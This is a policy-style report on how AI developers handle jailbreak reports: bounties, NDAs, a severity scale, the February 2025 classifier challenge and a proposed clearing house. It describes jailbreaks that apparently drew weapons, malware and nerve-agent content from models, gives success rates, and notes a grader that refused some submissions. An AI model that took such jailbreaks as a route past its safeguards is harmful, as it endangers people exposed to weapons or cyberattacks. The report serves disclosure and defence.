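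Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick did just as badly, but the company's later Muse Spark 1.1 did far better. Meta's systems blocked 114 of the 179 jailbreak attempts with the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off, and all 179 with it on. With reasoning on, they also blocked all 179 requests sent without the jailbreak, which suggests that Meta had protected the model against dangerous subjects in general rather than fixed this prompt. The researcher ran each test only once and used another AI model to grade the answers, but neither limitation can explain a drop in the jailbreak's success rate from nearly 100% to zero.

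### What OpenAI said in August 2025

OpenAI faced two sets of jailbreak claims in one week of August 2025. The first concerned gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Within hours of their release, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about illegal drugs, a nerve agent and malware. *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the technique resembled those Pliny had used on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so OpenAI's earlier fixes apparently left the basic approach usable.

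Gülen quotes no response from OpenAI to the screenshots. The company could not have patched copies that people had already downloaded, and it had more or less decided before release whether a jailbreak would need a fix. It had put gpt-oss-120b through "worst-case fine-tuning", which means training a model to be as dangerous as possible, in this case in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an attacker could achieve with it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the models did not cross the company's high-risk threshold.

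If that conclusion was right, a jailbreak of gpt-oss should not give anyone a dangerous ability in those two fields that OpenAI had not already considered. This is a better reason for not fixing a jailbreak than confidence in the safeguards, because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to the nerve agent in Pliny's screenshots.

OpenAI did respond to the second set of claims, about GPT-5, which it released on 7 August. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken the model within a day. A spokesperson replied that the company was "continually improving safeguards that make our models more robust against exploits like jailbreaks". In that statement, the spokesperson did not dispute the claims or promise to block the techniques.

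The jailbreaks probably did not surprise OpenAI. It had spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5, but its system card showed the model performing about as well as two older models on a standard jailbreak test. The reported answers were also not very alarming. NeuralTrust and Tenable, two of the groups that jailbroke the model, got instructions for a Molotov cocktail, which are easy to find elsewhere.

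SPLX, the third group, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6% with no safety system prompt and 57.1% with a basic one. ChatGPT users never get the model without a system prompt, so the 13.6% score matters mainly to businesses that build their own products on the model. It is unclear from OpenAI's reply whether it judged the findings minor or had not looked at them.

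### "Out of scope"

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The programmes cover more traditional problems, such as bugs that let someone read company data or get into another user's account. It makes some sense to treat jailbreaks differently, because an engineer can often fix a login bug permanently, while a jailbreak may work again as soon as someone rewords it.

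Google gives roughly this reason, saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and asks people to use the feedback tools inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and they received no acknowledgement after using it. The other was a form for reporting unlawful content, with a notice that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Both tools are for complaints about a single answer, and neither has a place to describe a technique that produces hundreds of such answers.

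Barton-Cooper and Gleave also reject Google's premise, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues partly support their argument, although the retrained classifier was weaker against altered attacks. Google is probably right that removing the underlying weakness takes years, but while it works on that, it could still accept reports of jailbreaks that it could block within a month.

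Google's longer-term work seems to be helping. In the MATS researcher's tests, turning on reasoning gave Gemini 2.5 Pro no protection, but it made the Gemini 3 and 3.1 models more resistant, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did better still. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro remained vulnerable. With the jailbreak applied, it fully answered 26 of the 29 requests about cyberattacks with reasoning off, and still answered 19 with reasoning on.

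*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. Anthropic and OpenAI, which made the two models that withstood it, accept at least some jailbreak reports, while the makers of the other two exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. With only four models, this could easily be a coincidence, or differences in spending on safeguards could explain both the policies and the results. The UK AI Security Institute had also found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, so withstanding this test did not make a model unbreakable.

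An exclusion is easy to defend when the developer has considered what the jailbreak obtains and found it harmless. For example, Anthropic does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, because the company publishes its system prompts anyway. Excluding every jailbreak is harder to defend, because it means rejecting reports of jailbreaks involving chemical weapons along with those involving song lyrics.

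### "No real uplift"

A developer that examines a jailbreak may conclude that the answers it produces are no more useful to an attacker than what is already available. Anthropic argued this about both June 2026 claims against Fable 5. It also uses this comparison in its rules for what the model's cyber classifiers should block.

The rules sort cyber requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Finding software flaws can be either high-risk or low-risk dual use. If other widely available models cannot find the flaw, Anthropic treats the request as high-risk and aims to block it. If they can, the request is low-risk and Anthropic would prefer to allow it, although the safety margin still blocks many such requests. A jailbreak that only gets Fable 5 to find flaws those other models can also find therefore gives the user nothing that Anthropic especially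 wants to withhold.

The reliability of a claim about uplift depends on the comparison behind it. When Meta released Llama 3.1, it stated that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", which *Mind the Mitigation Gap* criticises as vague. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing what Meta tested and how. After the Amazon report, Anthropic named some of the weaker models on which it had repeated the tasks, so other people can use those models, even if they can't see the exact tasks.

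A developer can also err by comparing other tools with the safeguarded version of its model instead of the jailbroken one. In its June announcement, Anthropic said that, because of its safeguards, Fable 5 gave attackers no unique offensive capabilities, unlike Mythos 5. That may be true in normal use, but it can't be a reason to dismiss a jailbreak, since a successful jailbreak removes the safeguards the claim depends on. Anthropic did compare the jailbroken model with other tools for the tasks in the Amazon report.

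### Accepting that some jailbreaks will always work

Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks in Fable 5 and launched it anyway. OpenAI has also acknowledged that it cannot eliminate jailbreaks, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article for security professionals. The article also describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Informally, people can phrase the same request in unlimited ways, so a finite list of rules will always miss some.

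The proof shows only that some jailbreak exists, which is a good reason to distrust anyone selling a jailbreak-proof model. Developers still have a lot of influence over whether the next one takes ten minutes or ten thousand hours to find. The proof also doesn't rule out fixing the particular jailbreak that someone has just reported.

The jailbreaks left unfixed at launch can include old ones that still work. 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that collects jailbreaks, tested techniques from its catalogue on Fable 5. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of them worked on the first day. There may have been more, because the model went offline before the tests were finished. 0DIN already knew about all 11, but Anthropic may not have. By comparison, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 was a large improvement.

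A count also gives every jailbreak equal weight and doesn't show how many of the 11 would matter to a competent attacker. Resilient Cyber compares this to the position of software companies, which long ago accepted that their products would always have flaws and began scoring the flaws so they could fix the worst first.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Without a common way to rate jailbreaks, a developer and a government can struggle to agree on how serious one is. In the dispute over Fable 5, people were still arguing about the flaw's severity in late June, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

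In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale to give companies and governments consistent terms for discussing jailbreak severity. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. They modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

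| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can already do the same | The output matches a cybersecurity expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt is enough, or the first or second try works |
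| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking knowledge the attacker still needs. If a jailbroken model produces ten possible attacks and only an expert could tell which one works, the score goes down. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak could be very valuable to an experienced hacker but so hard to use that few hackers could get it to work.

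The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, or "informational", however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a level of CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's examples range from a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, at CJS-4, to a basic database attack copied from common tutorials, at CJS-0.

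The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it. They may raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, as with the hidden critical flaw described earlier, or if the jailbreak combines with other unfixed findings to create a materially greater risk. They may also raise it if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon. Google keeps jailbreaks out of its reporting programme partly because they are hard to fix, but on this scale that difficulty would be a reason to rate them as more serious.

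### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain by asking what rating a jailbreak would deserve if it got a model to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. The flaw became public in December 2021.

Two of the three versions of the example are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw, Log4Shell. The jailbreak gets a more severe rating in both because it gives the attacker something that isn't available anywhere else. In the third version, someone jailbreaks a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in all three versions, but the tools available to attackers have changed.

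The 2021 case also shows why assessors need to be able to raise a rating. Suppose the technique could find only one vulnerability, Log4Shell. It would score very high on capability gain but zero on breadth. The total might then indicate only moderate severity, even though a secret way into a large share of the world's servers would be an emergency.

The rule against lowering a rating stops an assessor from reducing the calculated score, but a jailbreak's rating can still fall over time. A new assessment years later would use the tools available then and could produce a much lower score, as it does for Log4Shell.

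### Does the scale measure the right risk?

The CJS scale measures marginal risk, the danger a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. That makes sense for deciding whether to fix one jailbreak today. If a free scanner finds the same flaw as the jailbroken model, fixing the jailbreak will hardly inconvenience an attacker, but it may stop programmers from getting harmless help, as Anthropic's new classifier did.

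However, assessing only the marginal risk of each model can miss a large change that happens in small steps. If ten successive models each let a jailbreaker do 10% more than the best tools available at the time, an assessor might reasonably call every gain slight, or even zero. But by the tenth model, attackers could do about 2.6 times as much as at the start (1.1 to the power of 10).

If an attacker can jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, an assessor might count what those models can do as already available. A jailbreak that got the same help from Fable 5 would then score zero, and Anthropic would have less reason to fix it because its competitors had weak safeguards. If every developer reasoned this way, none would have much reason to be the first to strengthen its safeguards.

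0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scoring system that gives a technique a higher score if it breaks ten models than if it breaks one. On Anthropic's scale, by contrast, the capability gain could be smaller if nine other models give the same help. 0DIN's score is more useful to someone coordinating fixes across the industry, and Anthropic's to a single company working out what its own fix would achieve.

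Defenders of the CJS scale can reply that attackers have those other tools, and that ignoring them would lead companies to work on jailbreaks that make no difference. As Mitchell explains, the scale can also rate a technique as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or money needed for a harmful task, even if the task was already possible. This is a good answer for decisions about one jailbreak, but it is less convincing for the problem of gradual growth, for which developers also need a limit on what a model can do without its safeguards. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss against a high-risk threshold is closer to such a limit.

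Because zero gain ends the scoring, a small disagreement about capability gain can also change almost the whole rating. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak is so broad, easy and public that it gets 4 on the last three. It scores 13 out of 16 if the assessor gives it 1 for capability gain, but gets CJS-0 if the assessor gives it 0. Two honest experts could easily disagree about whether a gain is slight or nonexistent.

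The discoverability axis may also reward the wrong behaviour. Posting a jailbreak on X raises its score, while reporting it privately and keeping it secret helps to lower it. This difference accurately reflects the immediate danger, but if developers fix high-rated jailbreaks first, a researcher who wants a quick fix has a reason to publish.

Resilient Cyber raises a further objection, based on two decades of experience with CVSS. A CVSS score describes how bad a flaw could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected computer matters. Organisations still used it to set repair deadlines. The article cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a method that considers more context.

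The CJS scale has a similar gap, because none of its four axes covers what the model has access to. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live computer systems than in a customer service chatbot. Anthropic could hardly know what access every customer gives the model. Resilient Cyber expects that customers will have to adjust the ratings themselves and that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

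### Who does the grading?

The scale lets developers grade jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to give low grades, because they like to advertise how well their models withstood testing and a confirmed universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before launch, and has personal contacts at others. Even so, in his experience, companies listen but dispute the severity of findings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

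The rule against lowering a rating offers little protection here, because a developer that wanted a low rating could get one without breaking the rule, by deciding at the first step that the capability gain was zero. In the Fable 5 case, outsiders would have had to accept Anthropic's judgement of the capability gain, because almost none of them had read the Amazon report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave still support the scale and want developers to adopt something like it for other catastrophic risks. They would add an appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval and would have to include the decision in published statistics, so regularly grading jailbreaks too low would damage its reputation. In the longer term, they want an outside organisation to receive and grade reports.

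Resilient Cyber would rather move the scale to an existing industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities generally. Resilient Cyber discloses that its author is a founding member of that project. Other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale to OWASP would involve more people from outside the developers while keeping the developers involved.

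So far, developers' own organisations have done the most to develop a shared rating system. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) says the system considers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes, so the Forum's proposal probably builds on the July draft. A shared system would make it harder for each company to invent a flattering scale, but it would not by itself change who assigns the scores.

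### Does fear of lawsuits encourage silence?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may have a legal reason to leave reports unanswered. If a developer confirms in writing that a jailbreak produces real instructions for a weapon, and someone later uses them, victims could use the document to argue that the company knew about the danger and was negligent. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that fear of this could discourage developers from documenting risks, since "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

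Nobody has produced an internal message or a former employee's account showing that a developer ignored a jailbreak report because of legal advice. An understaffed safety team would explain xAI's automated reply as well as legal advice would. Developers clearly care about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI backed away from it after a public backlash. But the testimony is evidence of what OpenAI wanted from lawmakers, not of how it handles jailbreak reports, and OpenAI is one of the two companies with formal programmes for those reports.

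Silence may not protect a company much, either. Barton-Cooper still has the email, the screenshots and the automated reply, and a court could read them as evidence that xAI had received a warning and done nothing. A reasoned assessment would probably look better, even if it concluded that the jailbreak needed no fix.

A written rating creates legal risks. If a developer rates a jailbreak CJS-0 and someone then uses it in a serious attack, the rating becomes evidence of the mistake. If the developer rates it CJS-4 and takes three months to fix it, the delay looks worse than it would without a rating. Lawyers who worry about such records might advise a company to rate as few jailbreaks as possible, or to say that jailbreaks are out of scope and rate none.

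## Do companies pay, hire or consult the people who break their models?

Developers pay outsiders to break their models, mostly through contracts with specialist firms and bounties with set terms. There is little public evidence that any leading developer has hired someone because of a viral jailbreak. Most accounts of private dealings with famous jailbreakers come from the jailbreakers themselves.

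### Contracts, contacts and grants

In the 2024 interview about the GPT-4o jailbreak, Pliny told VentureBeat that AI developers or their allies had made contact and were impressed. Pliny was living on contract work at the time, including some red-teaming, but did not name the clients. As far as Pliny knew, no government agency or private contractor had tried to buy a jailbreak.

Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast interview with Pliny and a colleague, John V, adds detail about the contracts but does not identify any developer as a client. The two lead BT6, a collective of 28 hackers. According to John V, frontier AI companies ask the group to test new technology under contracts that forbid it to discuss the work. BT6 asks them to publish the resulting data, and some then lose interest. The group accepts secrecy if it would otherwise get no access.

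Such clauses could explain why no client has come forward, but the group may also have few clients. The work may also have little to do with jailbreaks. Pliny said the group tries to avoid jobs that involve changing a model's personality or making it more restricted. Instead, it looks for holes through which an AI agent might leak data such as credit card details, and it recommends fixing the surrounding system before retraining the model. Pliny considers guardrails a waste of time as a safety measure, because an experienced attacker will quickly switch to another model. A developer that hired Pliny might therefore get a more secure product but a model that is no harder to jailbreak.

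*Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) lists Pliny among the people whose work the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was supporting with grants. The grants are for AI development outside the major labs, and the money came from an investor rather than an AI developer.

Developers consult institutions much more openly. After Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon, and the two companies then worked together on the severity scale. OpenAI had four private red-teaming firms attack GPT-5.6 before launch. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for several developers, including OpenAI. Two other specialist firms, Haize Labs and Gray Swan, attacked early versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Independent researchers rarely have such access. In Barton-Cooper and Gleave's experience,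 getting a finding noticed has required personal contacts on the right team.

Developers can also learn from jailbreakers without contacting them. Pliny keeps a public collection of prompts, and told Latent Space that Anthropic had trained heavily against one of them. John V said that several AI security startups copy material from the group's chat server, which has about 40,000 members, to build the filters they sell. Neither offered proof, but both claims are plausible because anyone can read the posts. A developer that can collect prompts for free has less reason to pay for them. But a contractor can report a flaw before launch, whereas attackers can see a public post as soon as the developer does.

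### The February 2025 challenge

Anthropic's paid programmes are much better documented. Its first bounty for Constitutional Classifiers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten weapons questions. Nobody found one. Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set this goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The results support this concern. Some reports contained at least partial answers to most of the questions, so the lack of a universal jailbreak did not mean that the classifiers had stopped every harmful answer.

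On 3 February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration of the classifiers. Anyone could try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the classifiers running, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. An automated grader compared each answer with one from an unguarded model to check whether it contained enough of the same detail.

Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on 5 February it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. More people probably tried, because 339 is also the number who passed the first level in Anthropic's chart.

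For five days nobody passed all eight levels. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days:

| Entrant | How Anthropic judged the result |
|---|---|
| Valen Tagliabue | First to pass all eight levels, but not with a universal jailbreak |
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova | First to pass all eight levels with a universal jailbreak |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Borderline universal, because the last question required feeding in parts of the answer and some others needed substantial changes |
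| Andres Aldana | Passed all eight levels, but not with a universal jailbreak |

Tagliabue and the team won the two advertised prizes. Anthropic also chose to pay the other two successful entrants, which brought the total to $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' combined effort. All but four of the 339 participants received nothing. The winners finished only after Anthropic announced the prizes, but they had also had several more days to work, so it is hard to tell whether the money made a difference.

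Anthropic later wrote that people found one universal jailbreak in its bounty programme, which is probably the team's. That count depends heavily on how "universal" is defined. An attacker who wanted answers to those eight questions could have used the work of any of the four. But a technique that needs substantial changes for each new question is slower to reuse, so a developer can reasonably worry about it less. Pliny complained to Latent Space that "one jailbreak" is vague when the questions change and each attempt takes several messages, and Senft-Grupp's borderline result lends this some support.

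The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live product it could have retrained them against attacks that worked and watched for accounts that kept triggering them. The challenge was harder in another way, because participants had only seven days.

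The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that a rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and it regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one level short. Pliny complained more broadly that the grader passed bad answers and failed good ones. Anthropic's estimate seems to cover mainly refusals, so it does not settle that complaint.

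### Who should get the data?

Pliny entered on the first day with a modified version of an old prompt and, by Pliny's account, got through about four levels. Then the page failed to show a new question, and Pliny resubmitted the previous answer, which the page kept accepting until the final level. VentureBeat reported the same day that a bug had let Pliny and others advance without jailbreaking the model. Anthropic fixed the bug and announced that nobody had won yet, and Pliny was back at the first level.

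Pliny was unwilling to start again without getting something in return, and asked whether Anthropic would publish the data it was collecting from volunteers. Anthropic added the cash prizes but did not release the data, and Pliny did not return. In the Latent Space interview, Pliny takes some credit for the prizes. The timing fits, since Anthropic announced them two days into the challenge.

There are good reasons to publish such data. Most of the people who produced it were never going to be paid, other developers could use it to train their own classifiers, and outsiders could check which jailbreaks were truly universal. However, the data includes prompts that worked, and perhaps the answers about chemical weapons that they produced. Pliny would accept a delay before publication. A delay would protect Claude if Anthropic used the time to retrain its classifiers, but it would not protect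 models whose developers did nothing or open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

Within days of the challenge ending, Anthropic published the general types of technique that had succeeded, and it later added the winners' names. Other developers could use this to decide where to look for weaknesses, but they could not retrain a classifier on it. Pliny has had more success with HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking competition whose organisers agreed to publish the data from a section that Pliny helped to run.

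### What the programmes offer and demand

Anthropic raised its top reward after the challenge. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a reward of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company ran the programme with HackerOne, which manages bounties, and gave participants early access to the classifiers. The programme again focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

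OpenAI has run bounties for biology jailbreaks of GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web. As with Anthropic's weapons bounties, researchers have to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before they can submit anything. They also can't see the company's grading criteria.

OpenAI took a different approach when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, announcing a $500,000 red-teaming challenge and inviting researchers around the world to report new kinds of risk. Gülen notes that Pliny posted the gpt-oss jailbreak on X instead of submitting it privately. Pliny may not have given up much, because the technique resembled earlier ones and the challenge was for novel risks. Keeping the jailbreak private would also have achieved less than usual because the models were open-weight.

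Anthropic's programme, run through HackerOne, is the newest and least restrictive, but it pays nothing. Anthropic announced it on 30 June 2026, the day the government lifted its controls on Fable 5. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA. Researchers can tell other affected developers, and they can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

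| Programme | Who can take part | Reward | What it covers | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons bounties | Researchers whom Anthropic accepts | Up to $15,000 at first, later up to $25,000 | Universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | NDA; no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's February 2025 challenge | Anyone | $55,000 in total | Eight questions about chemical weapons | Anthropic asked participants to follow its disclosure policy |
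| OpenAI's biology bounties | Researchers whom OpenAI accepts | Cash bounty | Biology jailbreaks of a particular product | NDA covering prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic's 2026 cyber programme | Anyone | None | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No NDA; publication once both sides agree on timing |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of outside pressure, not because these jailbreaks are less dangerous. The timing supports them, since the company had a strong incentive after the Fable 5 shutdown to show that it could handle reports well. But there is also a practical reason to treat cyber jailbreaks differently. If a jailbreak reveals a software flaw, the software's makers can fix the flaw, and the information then loses much of its value. Instructions for making a chemical weapon stay dangerous even after the developer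 fixes the jailbreak that produced them.

The lack of payment is harder to justify. Anthropic itself has written that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it. Unpaid reporting will attract people who want credit or want the flaw fixed, but it gives them no financial reason to turn down a criminal buyer.

### Do confidentiality agreements do more harm than good?

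Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the NDAs go well beyond what safety requires. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Neither agreement sets a date after which researchers may publish.

Their main worry is a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. A researcher who reports it to OpenAI under an NDA has no clear right to warn Anthropic or Google, so those companies' models may stay vulnerable to a known flaw. The agreements also prevent researchers from alerting a government that might want to act. Because the findings stay private, the public cannot tell how often people break these models or how long the repairs take.

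Developers can pass on the warnings themselves. The Frontier Model Forum has an arrangement for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share such information. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to let it test the new safeguards. This answers part of the objection, but the company whose model failed still decides whether to pass on the warning. The researcher cannot check whether it did, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant enough to report to the government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum's members to publish how much they use the arrangement.

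A second objection is that strict terms push people towards public posting. Someone who does not want to stay silent indefinitely, or whom a programme has turned away, may see posting on X as the only alternative. There is some evidence for this, but not much. Readers of Hacker News, a technology forum, mostly criticised the terms of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty, objecting that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected a submission and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report a flaw. One wrote that the subject matched their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". Complaints on a forum do not show how many capable researchers stayed away, or how many of those went on to publish a jailbreak.

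More flexible terms would probably not win over everyone who now posts on X. Pliny wants data to be open on principle and enjoys the contest with developers, and a post on launch day attracts far more attention than a report published three months later. Greater openness would probably matter more to people like Barton-Cooper, who tried to report privately to xAI.

Secrecy is important because attackers can use a jailbreak immediately if a researcher publishes it before the developer has fixed it. Publishing after the fix can also be risky, because the fix may not stop reworded versions, and the original prompt would give attackers a good place to start. The risk is greater when a jailbreak also works on other models, because the first developer may finish its fix in two weeks while a slower competitor has not begun. Publishing then mainly helps people who attack the competitor.

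This last problem is a reason to extend the embargo, but also to let the researcher tell the competitor. An NDA that hides the technique from other developers as well as attackers protects the first company's model but leaves the others vulnerable.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of the case for secrecy. They would let NDAs keep covering harmful answers and complete prompts, but would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed. Researchers could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. This is a modest request, since Anthropic itself published a general description of the successful techniques after the February 2025 challenge, and its cyber programme already lets researchers contact other developers.

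They also want reporting programmes to stay open all year and to cover every major type of harm. Some bounties last only a month or two and cover a single product, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak after the deadline may have nowhere to report it.

### The technique that Pliny held back

In July 2026 Pliny, who usually publishes jailbreaks soon after a launch, said they would withhold a universal technique to allow time for disclosure. It is unclear which developers received the details, whether any of them fixed the weakness, or whether Pliny later published the technique. The claim that the technique existed and was universal rests on Pliny's word.

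The decision at least shows that a jailbreaker who dislikes secrecy may accept it temporarily. Pliny had told Latent Space the previous December that data could come out after a delay. That position is consistent with the announcement but not with an indefinite NDA.

If the technique worked on several companies' models, reporting it would have been complicated. Anthropic's new programme would have accepted it without an NDA if it got Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. If it produced answers about biological weapons, it would have fallen under Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties, which require an NDA. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Pliny would have had to approach each company separately and persuade them all to work to the same date. With the usual 90-day period, any embargo that began in July would have ended by late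 October, even if the slowest developer wasn't ready.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation handle jailbreak reports. A researcher would report a jailbreak once, and the organisation would grade it against a standard that all the leading developers had helped write. Outside specialists would check dangerous answers. The organisation would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund that the developers supported, and release statistics on how often people had broken each model and how long the fixes took.

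The idea comes from software security. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has received reports of software flaws, helped affected companies coordinate repairs, and then published advisories. No single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who reviewed the Amazon report for Anthropic, helped establish these norms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote her as asking why anyone would sign an NDA for the privilege of telling a company what was wrong with it, especially without a guarantee of payment.

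Jailbreaks would be harder for the clearing house to handle than software flaws. A company can usually show that it has repaired a particular bug, and the embargo can then end. A developer that has blocked a jailbreak in 99% of cases may still be vulnerable to a rewording, so somebody has to decide how good a repair must be before the researcher can publish. A fixed deadline avoids that decision, but it will sometimes pass while the jailbreak still works. A deadline also can't protect copies of open-weight models that are already in use.

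A shared store of working jailbreaks would also be valuable to thieves, so the organisation would need strong security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that it verify the identity of people who submit reports. This is sensible because reports may contain instructions for weapons, but it could deter pseudonymous jailbreakers such as Pliny, who had their voices disguised for the podcast. They are among the people most likely to publish a jailbreak on X if they do not report it. The organisation could perhaps accept reports from anyone and check the identity only of those who want payment or access to other people's findings.

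Money from the developers could also compromise the organisation's independence, particularly if one threatened to leave after several harsh grades. Published statistics would help, because outsiders would notice if the grades became more lenient. Gleave has some interest in the outcome too, since FAR.AI does the sort of testing a clearing house might pay specialists to do. But the Center for a New American Security, the Frontier Model Forum and the biosecurity group SecureBio have made overlapping proposals.

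Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that a small part of the system already exists. In July 2026, a group from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. Researchers can use it without getting into a bounty programme or knowing someone at the company. The project is at an early stage, and developers can choose whether to engage with it or respond to reports.

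## Which responses were followed by fewer or harder breaks?

A better reporting system would help only if developers' responses made their models harder to break. The most direct check is to compare how long skilled attackers take to find a universal jailbreak before and after a response. They should look for a new jailbreak each time instead of retrying an old prompt. The two models should be similar, and the attackers should have the same skill, access and list of forbidden requests both times.

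Published evidence rarely meets this standard. The UK AI Security Institute's evidence comes closest, because the institute attacks most of the leading developers' models and sometimes publishes how long its experts took to break them.

### Why viral posts are a poor measure

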